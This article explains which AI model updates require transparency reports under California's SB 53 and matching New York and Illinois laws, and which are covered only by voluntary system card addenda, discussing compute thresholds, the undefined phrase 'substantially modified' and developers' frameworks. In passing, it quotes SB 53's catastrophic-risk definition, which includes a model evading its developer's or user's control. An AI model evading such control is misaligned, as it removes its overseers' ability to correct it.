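# Which AI model updates require new documentation by law, and which depend on voluntary system card addenda

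## Kinds of model update and the documents that can follow them

A model update is any change to a released AI model, or to how its developer serves it, that can alter the model's behaviour. Developers make such changes often, and only some lead to a public document. On 3 October 2025, for example, OpenAI changed ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in mental distress. It announced the change in four short paragraphs of its *Model Release Notes*, a running log of model changes. On 27 October, OpenAI published test scores in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which extended the safety document released with GPT-5 that August.

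OpenAI kept the name GPT-5 Instant after the October update and distinguished the two versions by date. In the update, OpenAI trained the model further and changed the routing, which determines which of several models answers a message. ChatGPT had been sending conversations with signs of acute distress to slower "reasoning" models, but from 3 October it sent them to the updated GPT-5 Instant. The addendum includes scores for the updated model but doesn't cover the routing. The two changes could differ in whether they called for a document.

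### What a developer can change

A language model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, that a computer uses to predict the next token (a word or part of one). Training adjusts these numbers, and training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in FLOP. For any update, it helps to establish early whether the weights changed and whether the developer used training compute.

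| Change | What the developer does | Do the weights change? | Does it use training compute? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New pretraining run | Trains a new base model from scratch | Yes | Yes, a great deal |
| Further post-training | Trains an existing model further | Yes | Yes, from very little to a great deal |
| Distillation | Trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one | The smaller model gets new weights; the larger one keeps its own | Yes |
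| Rollback | Puts an earlier version back into service | Yes, back to old values | No |
| Compression for serving | Stores the weights less precisely, to run the model more cheaply | Yes, through rounding | Usually none |
| System prompt | Rewrites the standing instructions that precede each conversation | No | No |
| Safety classifiers | Changes the separate models that screen requests and answers | No | Only for the classifier |
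| Tools | Connects or removes search, file handling and the like | No | Only if the developer trains the model to use the tool |
| Routing | Changes which model answers which message | No | Only for the router |
| Reasoning effort | Changes how long the model works before it answers | No | No, though each answer costs more or less to produce |

Pretraining produces the base model. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), describes the process as training a predictor on a very large corpus of data. OpenAI used trillions of tokens of text even for gpt-oss, a pair of freely downloadable models from August 2025. A base model continues text well but is not much use as an assistant.

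Post-training is the training that follows pretraining. It usually includes fine-tuning on example answers and then reinforcement learning, which makes answers that score well more likely. In a short explainer, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) credits pretraining with the model's knowledge and post-training with making that knowledge accessible. The harness, meaning the software around the model, then puts the knowledge to use. A developer can post-train one base model many times, and each round can become a release. The October 2025 update fits this description. In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI listed post-training and product changes as its two ways of reducing unsafe responses, but gave no compute figure.

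It can be hard to tell whether an update belongs in the first or second row of the table. In January 2025 OpenAI moved the training cutoff of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, from November 2023 to June 2024. The model must have been trained on seven months of newer text, which sounds more like extra pretraining than a correction of tone. OpenAI disclosed neither the method nor the compute, and it kept the name GPT-4o.

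Distillation is training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, so that the smaller model picks up much of the larger one's behaviour but costs less to run. The developer pays to train the small model and to run the large one to produce the examples. Outsiders often can't tell whether a small model was distilled. For example, OpenAI introduced GPT-5-Codex-Mini as a smaller and cheaper version of its coding model GPT-5-Codex, but did not explain how it made one from the other.

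Two kinds of update change the weights with little or no training, so a test that counts only compute will miss both. One is the rollback, as in June 2025, when OpenAI withdrew a version of its o4-mini model less than a week after deploying it because automated monitoring had detected a rise in content flags. The other is compression, most commonly quantization, in which the developer stores each weight with fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 4 cuts the memory for the weights to a quarter and changes nearly every weight by rounding it to the closest value the coarser format allows. Whether the result is still "the same model" is arguable, but its behaviour can change regardless, and some developers add a little training afterwards to repair the damage.

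The remaining rows cover updates that leave the main model's weights unchanged, though users may notice them just as much. On 22 January 2026 OpenAI changed the system prompt of GPT-5.2 Instant to make it more conversational. On 10 February it updated GPT-5.2 Instant again to give it a more measured tone, but did not say how. Both updates looked like changes in tone to users, but only OpenAI knows whether the second involved training, which would put it in a different row of the table from the first.

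OpenAI could loosen a safety classifier without changing some of its published safety test scores. In its *GPT-5.6* (2026) document on the August update, the company explains that it tests for disallowed content without system-level safeguards, which is a sensible way to see how the model behaves by itself. Its jailbreak tests, which use prompts built to get around a model's refusals, also leave out much of the protection used in production, such as classifiers.

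Developers can add a tool to a model with or without further training. When OpenAI added canvas, a writing and coding workspace, to ChatGPT in October 2024, it trained GPT-4o to recognise when to open it. Switching a tool off needs no training.

A developer can change which model answers a request without a release. At launch, OpenAI described GPT-5 as a system with a fast model, a reasoning model and a router that chooses between them, and said smaller versions take over once a user reaches a usage limit. OpenAI trains the router continuously on signals such as users switching models by hand. Nick Turley, OpenAI's head of ChatGPT, said that safety routing works message by message and that ChatGPT names the active model only when asked (quoted in Willison, 2025).

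Developers can adjust a model's reasoning effort without changing its weights. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI did this to GPT-5.2 Thinking, shortening the Standard and Light thinking times because users seemed to prefer faster answers. It accidentally shortened the Extended setting too, and restored it on 4 February. Reasoning effort also affects the test scores that documents report. For the August 2026 update, OpenAI ran its safety tests at the lowest effort available in the product, where most use happens, and its dangerous-capability tests at the highest.

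### What each document contains

A system card, which some developers call a model card, is a developer's public document on a model's testing, risks and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is a recent full-length example. It outlines the training data and reports tests on harmful requests, jailbreaks and prompt injection (hostile instructions hidden in material the model reads). It also covers the model's alignment and the safeguards OpenAI applied while its own staff used the model. Finally, it rates the model's capabilities under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on severe risks, and gives the company's first "Critical" rating for cybersecurity.

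A card can change after publication. Within four weeks, the Astra card's change log had six entries. One corrected health scores that a misconfigured test had distorted. Others added appendices on two more models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and on "dots", a line of always-on agents that run on Astra. Documentation for a new model can therefore appear in an appendix to an older model's card, even if there is no card under the new model's name.

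An addendum is a shorter document that extends an earlier card to cover an update. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) contains new scores on the standard safety tests and a single paragraph on severe risks. In that paragraph, OpenAI gives GPT-5.1 the same "High" rating as GPT-5 for biology and chemistry, and reports that near-final versions had no plausible chance of reaching that level in cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. Readers have to consult the GPT-5 card for a description of the safeguards.

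A document's title doesn't reliably show what kind of document it is. OpenAI's *Update to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) covers GPT-5.2. The August 2026 document is headed "August Updates", but OpenAI calls it a system card in the text and includes a full round of dangerous-capability tests. In late November 2026, OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page listed GPT-6.1 Terra as an addendum to the Astra card, while GPT-Live-1.1, also numbered as a point release, had its own system card.

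A release note is a short description of the changes users can expect to notice. Most of OpenAI's are a paragraph or two long and include no safety scores. In one from March 2026, OpenAI promised fewer teaser-style phrases from GPT-5.3 Instant and little else. In an August 2024 note on GPT-4o, OpenAI admitted that it could not describe exactly how the new version's answers differed, and called measuring such differences an open research problem. But the notes cover changes that system cards mostly leave out, such as the system prompt change and the thinking-time changes of early 2026. When an update doesn't change the model's weights, a release note may be the only record of it.

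### Why a version number does not show the size of a change

A point release is an announced new version within a model family, such as GPT-5.1 after GPT-5. A model's name or version number doesn't reliably show how much has changed. OpenAI's o3-pro, from June 2025, had a new name but used the same underlying model as o3, set to think for longer, and OpenAI referred readers to the existing o3 card for safety details. Conversely, after 6 August 2026 OpenAI had two different models in service under the name GPT-5.6 Sol, distinguished only by month, with the July version in the coding product Codex and the August version in ordinary ChatGPT conversations.

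In November 2026 Pachocki added some numerical evidence by publishing the log-perplexity of OpenAI's base models. This score is calculated on text the model has not seen, by taking the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, then averaging the results. A token with a probability of one half contributes 0.69 and a token with a probability of one quarter contributes 1.39, so a lower score means better prediction.

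In the newsletter commentary *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds little difference in these scores between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, but a very large one between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2. On this reading, the move from "4" to "5" came almost entirely from post-training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) estimate that the score fell by roughly 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

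These figures come from a small sample of OpenAI's own code. OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which may distort comparisons between models from before and after the change. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts it. Even if the scores are sound, they leave out post-training and don't show how much compute was used. Raschka would like to see the same chart plotted against training FLOP, which would also help people outside the company apply a legal threshold.

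### The order of questions

A developer may document a model update because US state law requires it, because EU law requires it, or by choice. The main state law is California's SB 53, which requires developers to publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new or "substantially modified" frontier model. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to document them, and EU guidelines extend some of these duties to companies that modify someone else's model heavily enough. The voluntary documents are cards, addenda and notes.

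Whether an update needs a document under any of these depends on the answers to five questions, best taken in this order.

1. **Who made the change?** The EU applies one set of tests to the original developer and another to a downstream modifier, a company that changes a model first developed by another. Until this is settled, it isn't clear which threshold to calculate.
2. **What changed?** Announcements often bundle several changes, as OpenAI's did in October 2025. Each needs its own row in the table above.
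3. **How much training compute did it use?** If the answer is none, the EU's compute threshold for modifiers drops out at once. Otherwise the developer can look the figure up, and everyone else has to estimate it.
4. **Who received the model?** A model can go to the public, to selected customers or only to the developer's own staff. OpenAI's staff used GPT-6 Astra before its release, and two groups of customers had different versions of GPT-5.6 Sol at the same time.
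5. **What has the developer promised?** SB 53 holds large developers to the risk-management frameworks they publish, so a company's own wording can matter as much as the statute's. Other promises carry only reputational weight. In October 2025 OpenAI undertook to include emotional reliance and mental health emergencies in its standard safety tests for future releases, and both were in the GPT-5.1 addendum 16 days later.

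## Testing an update against California, New York and Illinois law

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act take effect on 1 January 2027. Their triggers match California's almost word for word, so a developer that works through the California tests has done most of the analysis for all three states. OpenAI released the October 2025 update and GPT-5.1 before any of these laws applied, so the laws cannot have required the addenda.

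SB 53 defines its terms in section 22757.11 of California's Business and Professions Code and sets out the duty to publish in section 22757.12. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI policy documents, gives the enacted text. A developer must publish a transparency report for an update only if the update meets all four of these tests.

| Test | Provision | Answer is yes if |
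|---|---|---|
| Is the company a frontier developer? | 22757.11(h) | It has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model, and has used or intends to use more than 10^26 operations on it |
| Is the model a frontier model? | 22757.11(f) and (i) | It is a general-purpose model whose training, including later training, took more than 10^26 operations |
| Is the company deploying it? | 22757.11(e) | It makes the model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software |
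| Is it new or substantially modified? | 22757.12(c)(1) | It is a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one |

The developer test includes computing power that a company intends to use, so a company that starts a run planned at 3×10^26 operations is a frontier developer from the first day, before the total reaches 10^26. Revenue is not a factor in any of the four tests and affects only how much the report must contain.

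The model test excludes specialised models, because a foundation model must have broad training data, general output and a wide range of possible tasks. A safety classifier that only sorts requests into allowed and disallowed doesn't meet these criteria, so replacing it doesn't by itself put a new frontier model into service.

### How the compute adds up

Under section 22757.11(i)(2), the total includes the original training run and any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications" the developer later applies. A model pretrained with 9×10^25 operations is below the threshold, but if the developer then uses 2×10^25 on reinforcement learning, the total rises to 1.1×10^26 and the model becomes a frontier model. *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a note by the law firm Cooley, likewise concludes from New York's identical wording that post-training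 can push a model over the threshold even if pretraining did not.

A model can also cross the line in small steps, as in this invented history.

| Training step | Operations added | Running total | More than 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 9.0×10^25 | 9.0×10^25 | No |
| Reinforcement learning before launch | 0.4×10^25 | 9.4×10^25 | No |
| First update | 0.3×10^25 | 9.7×10^25 | No |
| Second update | 0.2×10^25 | 9.9×10^25 | No |
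| Third update | 0.2×10^25 | 1.01×10^26 | Yes |

The third update takes no more compute than the second, and users might not notice either. But until the third update the developer had no "existing frontier model" to modify, so the natural reading is that the updated version is a new frontier model. If so, the developer must produce a report even if the change was small. The statute doesn't address this case directly, and a developer could object that a small fine-tune doesn't create a new model. A developer near 10^26 needs a running total of compute to know which update crosses the threshold.

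The total counts only the operations used for one model and the models it was built from. If the developer makes two separate versions from the same 9×10^25-operation base and uses another 0.6×10^25 operations on each, it has used 1.02×10^26 altogether, but neither version is a frontier model because each took only 9.6×10^25.

Once a model exceeds the compute threshold, every later version of it does too. If a developer fine-tuned a model trained with 5×10^26 operations using another 10^21, two millionths of the original compute, the result would still exceed the threshold, as would a compressed copy. SB 53 sets no minimum amount of compute for an update, so for a developer's largest models, the question is nearly always whether the update "substantially" modifies the model.

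Distillation trains a small model on a larger model's outputs. If the larger model took 3×10^26 operations to train and the small one takes 2×10^25, the small model's own training is well under the threshold. Curl (2025), in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, warns that developers could use distillation to escape SB 53 while offering close to frontier capabilities, and suggests also counting the larger model's compute. The text of SB 53 gives little support for counting it this way. New York's original RAISE Act covered models distilled from frontier models, but as Cooley notes, the 2026 amendments removed that provision.

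### Fine-tuning another company's model

If a company downloads a model that took 3×10^26 operations to train and fine-tunes it with 10^23 of its own, the result is a frontier model because the count includes the original training run. But the company is probably not a frontier developer. That definition, in section 22757.11(h), depends on the computing power "the person has used, or intends to use", and this company has used a thousandth of the threshold.

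New York's law defines a frontier developer in the same words as California's. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) interprets New York's law as excluding companies that only use, deploy, license, host or build applications on other developers' models, but doesn't list fine-tuning among the excluded activities. Cooley advises companies that fine-tune or retrain frontier models to check whether the law covers them.

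Curl argues for the wider reading, in which the base model's compute counts toward the fine-tuner's total. Under that reading, Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models extensively, might technically become a frontier developer by fine-tuning one for customer service. Curl thinks this would cover companies the law was not aimed at. But under the narrower reading, companies such as Cursor and Harvey could fine-tune open-weight models and deploy near-frontier models with little oversight.

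The narrower reading seems better. Curl relies on the definition of a frontier model, which adds up compute across stages, and doesn't discuss the separate definition of a frontier developer. If the developer definition imported that whole sum by referring back to the model definition, the words "the person has used" would add nothing, because anyone who did any training on top of a frontier model would qualify. The wider reading would also cover small firms, since the basic reporting duty applies regardless of revenue, and the Legislature's findings in SB 53 include a wish to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. It would also be hard to apply in practice, because Alibaba has not disclosed how much compute it used to train Qwen, so a fine-tuner couldn't calculate the total.

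SB 1047, the broader California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, dealt with fine-tuning explicitly. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 1047*, an earlier version of the bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million, and any model made by fine-tuning one of those with at least 3×10^25 operations. Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047* says the fine-tuner would have been responsible if the fine-tuning cost $10 million or more, and the original developer otherwise. SB 53 has no equivalent of either fine-tuning rule.

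The table shows how both laws would apply to four cases, assuming that any model or fine-tune large enough for SB 1047 would also have met the bill's cost conditions.

| Original model | Fine-tuner adds | SB 53, counting only the fine-tuner's compute | SB 53, counting the original compute too | SB 1047's fine-tuning rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3×10^26 | 10^23 | Fine-tuner not covered | Fine-tuner covered | Original developer responsible |
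| 3×10^26 | 5×10^25 | Fine-tuner not covered | Fine-tuner covered | Fine-tuner responsible |
| 3×10^26 | 1.2×10^26 | Fine-tuner covered | Fine-tuner covered | Fine-tuner responsible |
| 8×10^25 | 8×10^25 | Fine-tuner not covered | Fine-tuner covered | Don't apply, as the original is below 10^26 |

The narrower reading gives an awkward result in the last row. The finished model took 1.6×10^26 operations and is a frontier model, but there is no frontier developer to write a report, because neither company used more than 10^26. Such cases are probably rare now, because few companies use as much compute to adapt a model as its developer used to make it.

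### When a developer deploys an update

OpenAI did not deploy GPT-6 Astra under SB 53 when its own employees used the model before release, because employees are not a third party. Giving outsiders access for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating a model does not count as deployment either, so a developer can send an unreleased version to outside safety testers without publishing anything.

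A paid preview for selected customers is probably a deployment, because the customers mostly use the model for their own work, even if they also send back comments. The report would then be due when the preview begins, and a developer that waits for the general launch may be late.

For purely internal use, the required document is confidential. Under section 22757.12(d), a large frontier developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists this among the late changes made to address opponents' concerns, and says the Legislature removed these assessments from the public disclosure requirements.

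An update counts as deployed as soon as customers' requests reach the new version, even if the developer doesn't rename the model or announce the change. If the update is substantial, the report is due by then. In October 2025, OpenAI published the addendum 24 days after it put the updated model into service. It would have missed the deadline if SB 53 had been in force and the change had been substantial.

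### What the report must contain

Every frontier developer's report must give seven facts, listed in section 22757.12(c)(1):

- the developer's website
- a way for a person to contact the developer
- the model's release date
- the languages it supports
- the types of output it can produce, such as text or audio
- its intended uses
- any general restrictions or conditions on its use

A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Under (c)(2) it must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, and any other steps it took under its frontier AI framework.

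A developer below the revenue threshold can meet its whole obligation with a one-page document that contains no safety information. Because the test uses the previous year's revenue, a company that earned $400 million in 2025 and $900 million in 2026 could publish the short version through the end of 2026 but would have to publish the full version from 1 January 2027.

Even the full version covers a narrow range of risks. Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will play a material part in a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion in property damage. In that incident, the model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control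 of its developer or user. The definition doesn't cover scores on mental health conversations, ordinary harmful requests and most jailbreaks, which fill much of a typical addendum.

SB 53 doesn't specify which tests a developer must run. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection calls the bill "very light-touch" and notes that it sets no particular standards for the disclosures. The developer summarizes whatever assessments it made under its own framework, so if that framework calls for only a brief check after a small update, a brief summary is enough.

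### What "substantially modified" means

Section 22757.11 defines twelve terms, but "substantially modified" isn't one of them. Large frontier developers must publish how they decide whether a modification is substantial. Smaller frontier developers don't have to, so they may have no written policy to go by either. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to some of the law's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but it isn't required to address "substantially modified".

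SB 53 deals with catastrophic risk, so a modification may be substantial when it might change the results of a catastrophic risk assessment. Alternatively, a modification may be substantial when it makes the existing report wrong, as adding audio output, a new set of languages or a new intended use would. Both readings fit the text, and both would allow many updates without a new report.

Another California law, AB 2013, requires developers of generative AI to publish documentation about their training data, and it sets a much lower bar for what counts as a substantial modification. Public.Law's *Civil Code section 3110* defines the term as "a new version, new release, or other update" that "materially changes" the "functionality or performance" of a generative AI system or service. The definition expressly includes the results of retraining or fine-tuning.

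If OpenAI made its October 2025 update under today's law, whether it owed a transparency report would depend on which approach applied. OpenAI trained the model further and measured a change in how it responded to people in distress, which would very likely be a substantial modification under AB 2013's wording. Under either of the other approaches, OpenAI would owe no transparency report, because it reported no new language, output type or intended use, and the update's purpose was unrelated to weapons, autonomous crime or loss of control.

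A court could reasonably look to AB 2013 when interpreting SB 53. The California Legislature used nearly the same phrase in both laws for a similar purpose, to set when an AI developer must publish again. It was also aware of the earlier law, since the official digest of *SB 53* opens by describing AB 2013's duty, including the phrase "substantial modification", as existing law.

There are good reasons not to treat AB 2013's definition as controlling under SB 53. AB 2013's definitions apply only "for purposes of this title", meaning that part of the Civil Code, and SB 53 is in a different code. AB 2013 also covers a "system or service", which includes a good deal of software around the model, while SB 53's trigger concerns a modified model. The Legislature could have copied or cross-referenced the earlier definition and did neither. The strongest reason is that section 22757.12(a)(6) requires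 each large frontier developer to explain how it decides whether a model has been modified enough to trigger disclosure. That requirement would be odd if the Civil Code definition already applied to every developer.

So AB 2013 is probably useful as evidence of what the phrase ordinarily means, not as a binding rule under SB 53. It may matter most for a smaller frontier developer, which has no published criterion of its own. Even then, the definition mostly replaces "substantially" with "materially", so someone still has to decide how much change is enough.

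An update can trigger AB 2013 even when SB 53 doesn't apply. Public.Law's *Civil Code section 3111* requires the developer to post training-data documentation before each substantial modification becomes publicly available to Californians. The law has no compute threshold, and "developer" includes anyone who substantially modifies a system for public use. The company that fine-tuned a model with 10^23 operations is probably outside SB 53, but it could easily have to post this documentation. The document is a high-level summary of the datasets, including their sources, whether they contain copyrighted or personal material, and when the developer collected the data, but it does not cover safety testing.

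SB 53 is also unclear about updates that don't change a model's weights. It defines an AI model broadly, as an "engineered or machine-based system" that turns inputs into outputs, so a new system prompt arguably modifies the model. But the definitions of foundation model and frontier model both depend on training, which suggests that the Legislature meant the trained model. The second reading looks stronger, though it isn't settled enough for a developer to rely on when making a drastic change to its safeguards.

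### When a system card counts as the report

Under section 22757.12(c)(3), a developer can publish the information required in a transparency report as part of a larger document, "including a system card or model card" (codified text in Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*). This is convenient for companies that already publish cards, but it also means that a legally required document and a voluntary one can look exactly alike.

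In August 2026, after SB 53 took effect, OpenAI published a document on GPT-5.6, a retrained version of a model already in service. The document included a full round of dangerous-capability tests. OpenAI might have concluded that the update was a substantial modification, or it might have published the document voluntarily. SB 53 does not require developers to state which.

The presence of the seven basic facts weakly suggests that the developer was following the statute, since few people writing a voluntary safety addendum would list the supported languages or a contact address. Their absence is even less conclusive, because the developer may have judged that no report was due, put the facts on another page of its website, or failed to comply. It may also have redacted information. Section 22757.12(f) allows redactions to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security,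 or to comply with other laws, but the developer must describe and justify them as far as those concerns permit.

Short addenda carry a risk for developers too. The GPT-5.1 addendum relied on the earlier GPT-5 card to describe safeguards. A large developer that did this today for a substantially modified model would have to argue that the two documents together make up one report, although the clause refers to information published in "a larger document", in the singular. A developer that thinks a report might be due would be safer repeating all the required items in the addendum, which would add perhaps a page.

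### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the original RAISE Act in December 2025 and a heavily amended version on 27 March 2026. The original did not require a transparency report. The amendments added California's transparency report requirement and its definitions of a frontier developer and a frontier model (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026). Illinois followed when Governor Pritzker signed its act on 6 July 2026, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

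| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger for the report | 22757.12(c)(1) | 1421(3)(a) | 10(c)(1) |
| Trigger in force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Large developers need a framework from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |
| Access that isn't deployment | Developing or evaluating the model | Developing or evaluating the model | Researching, developing or evaluating the model |
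| Clause on system cards | 22757.12(c)(3) | 1421(3)(c) | 10(c)(4) |
| Special format | None | None | Machine-readable risk summaries |

In all three states, the report is due by the time a developer deploys a new or "substantially modified" frontier model. None of the statutes defines "substantially modified", as Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* points out for Illinois. A model already in service when the New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027 doesn't seem to need a report under either law at that point. The duty would begin with the next new or substantially modified version.

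New York's law covers only frontier models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state, a limit that will hardly matter for a model on general sale across the United States. It exempts the Empire AI research consortium, and New York's accredited colleges and universities when they do academic AI research. The state's financial regulator can make rules under the law, so the details could change without a new statute.

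The enacted text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* supports a start date of 1 January 2027 for transparency reports. Section 99 brings the whole act into force on that date, and section 10(c), on transparency reports, has no date of its own. Section 10(a), on frameworks, and section 10(d), on independent audits, specify 1 January 2028. Wilson Sonsini also says most of the act takes effect in 2027, with the framework and audit duties starting later. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, written after the bill passed but before the governor signed it, gives 1 January 2028 as the start date for transparency reports.

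During 2027, Illinois will require a large developer to summarise risk assessments made under its framework, but won't yet require it to have a framework. In practice, a company of that size should already have one because of California's law, and can summarise the assessments it made under that.

Illinois also defines a frontier developer differently from California, which could matter to companies that fine-tune. Its definition covers a person who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications" for a frontier model, and omits California's phrase about what "the person has used." A fine-tuner can still argue that its own training must use more than 10^26 operations for the definition to apply. But the specifications expressly include the original training run, so Curl's cumulative reading is more likely to succeed in Illinois than in California.

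A single system card can satisfy both California and New York law, but it may not be enough for a large developer in Illinois. Section 10(c)(3) of the Illinois act requires the catastrophic risk summaries in a machine-readable format, a term the act doesn't define. Under the clause on system cards, publishing a card can satisfy paragraphs (1) and (2), which cover the report's contents, but the clause doesn't mention paragraph (3). A card published as an ordinary web page or PDF might therefore not meet the format requirement. If large developers attach a data file only when they believe a report is due, outsiders will be better able to tell required addenda from voluntary ones.

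## Finding the developer's own definition of a substantial modification

Section 22757.12(a)(6) requires a large frontier developer to describe in its frontier AI framework how it determines when its models are "substantially modified enough to require disclosures". This is one of ten topics the framework must cover. Since SB 53 doesn't define the phrase, the developer writes the test it must later meet. Anyone deciding whether such a company owed a report should look for that test first, but the framework may not contain one. OpenAI's framework of May 2026 and xAI's frameworks of December 2025 and June 2026 state no test for California's report.

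Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025), a law-firm summary, describes the topic as "defining when models are" substantially modified. The statute calls for slightly less, a description of how the developer decides. A developer could arguably provide that by naming the staff who decide and the evidence they consider, without setting a threshold in advance. Leaving the topic out is harder to justify. Paragraph (6) also calls for "any criteria that trigger updates" to the framework, and a developer with no such criteria has nothing to describe, but the word "any" doesn't extend to the part about modified models.

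Paragraph (6) deals with both revisions to the framework, which is a policy document, and changes to the models. These are easy to confuse, and a company can describe its framework revisions at length without addressing changes to its models.

### How far the developer's own test binds it

The California Legislature requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework, so the developer must follow any criterion it publishes there. Suppose a company promises a new report whenever an update raises a model's score on a cyberattack test by at least ten percentage points, then deploys an update that raises the score by twelve and publishes nothing. The company has violated its framework, even if it argues that twelve points isn't substantial.

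A company may follow a narrow criterion in its own framework and still owe a report. For example, a framework might require a report only when a model gets a new name. If the company keeps the name but retrains the model so heavily that it can now help design a weapon, it probably still owes a report, because section 22757.12(c)(1) imposes the duty separately and doesn't leave the meaning of "substantially modified" to the developer. That clause also covers smaller frontier developers, which don't need a framework, so the phrase must have a meaning that doesn't depend on one.

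It is safer to assume that an update needs a report if it meets the company's criterion, and that it may need one even if it doesn't. The company could argue that the Legislature left the decision to the developer by asking how "the large frontier developer determines" the matter, and a court would probably give weight to a reasonable criterion that the company published before any dispute. But accepted in full, that argument would let the largest companies define a substantial modification so narrowly that no update would require a report.

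SB 53 does not require smaller frontier developers to have a written criterion, and section 22757.15 sets civil penalties only for large developers. A frontier developer with $400 million in revenue that skips a required report therefore breaks the law but does not risk a fine under SB 53.

A large company can change its criterion. It must publish the new version of its framework and a justification within 30 days of a "material modification". If it relaxed the criterion on 1 March and deployed an update on 5 March, the public might not see the new wording until 31 March. The statute doesn't settle whether the company could rely on the new wording for the 5 March update, but it would have trouble doing so because it has to comply with the framework it publishes. Anyone checking an old update therefore needs the version that was on the company's website on the day of deployment.

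### Which document to read

Several companies have more than one safety framework, and the best-known one is often not the one they use for California's SB 53. OpenAI designates its *Frontier Governance Framework* as its framework under that law and keeps the older Preparedness Framework as a statement of its own approach, which sometimes goes beyond what the law requires. Anthropic likewise has a voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy and uses a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) dates the company's announcement to 19 December 2025 and describes Anthropic as the first major AI company to detail its plans.

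For other companies, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* is a useful starting point. It lists twelve policies, including Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, Meta's Frontier AI Framework, Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework and Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework. But the policies it lists for OpenAI and Anthropic, the Preparedness Framework and the Responsible Scaling Policy, are not those companies' California documents. The first step for Google, Meta, Microsoft or Amazon is therefore to establish which document the company designates for SB 53. All four are far above the revenue threshold, so the duty to state a criterion applies to any of them that is a frontier developer.

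Once you have the right document, you can quickly search it for "substantially modified" and "transparency report". If neither search turns up a criterion, the section on updating reports is the next place to look.

### What the published frameworks count

In the model reporting section of its framework, OpenAI treats California's transparency report and the EU's Model Report as the same document. It promises to update that document if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the basis for accepting a model's risks "has been materially undermined". Its examples are a material change in capabilities through further post-training, a new use or integration that materially increases risk, and a serious incident. These would work fairly well as a definition of a substantial modification for California, but OpenAI makes the promise only for models "that are subject to the EU AI Act".

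OpenAI's promise doesn't ensure that it will meet California's deadline. OpenAI could argue that the promise covers the California report, because any model it sells in both the EU and California is subject to the EU Act. But OpenAI promises an update "after completing a systemic risk assessment" and doesn't tie it to deployment, whereas California's report is due by the time the modified model goes into service. At its six-monthly reviews, OpenAI also treats an update as unnecessary if it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month, an exception that SB 53 doesn't include. If OpenAI deployed a substantially modified model on 1 June and planned a stronger one for 25 June, California's report would still be due on 1 June.

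The framework's next paragraph, headed "Light touch evaluations", isn't limited to models under the EU Act. OpenAI writes that it "may from time to time" run lighter tests to find out whether the report needs updating, either when it releases an updated model or when it has reason to believe a model's risk profile has materially changed. This is the closest OpenAI comes to describing how it decides for California, but it doesn't commit to running the tests or say which results would lead to a new report.

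OpenAI is much more thorough about revising the framework itself. It commits to an assessment at least every 12 months, board-level oversight of material changes, and a changelog with justifications within 30 days. These commitments address the first half of paragraph (6), but OpenAI addresses the second half only partly at best.

xAI, which develops the Grok models, stated in xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) that the document complied with SB 53. It gave no criterion for a substantial modification. The nearest passages are a plan to revise the framework "before major new capabilities are launched" and an option to share benchmark results "upon new major releases". The first concerns the framework and the second is voluntary.

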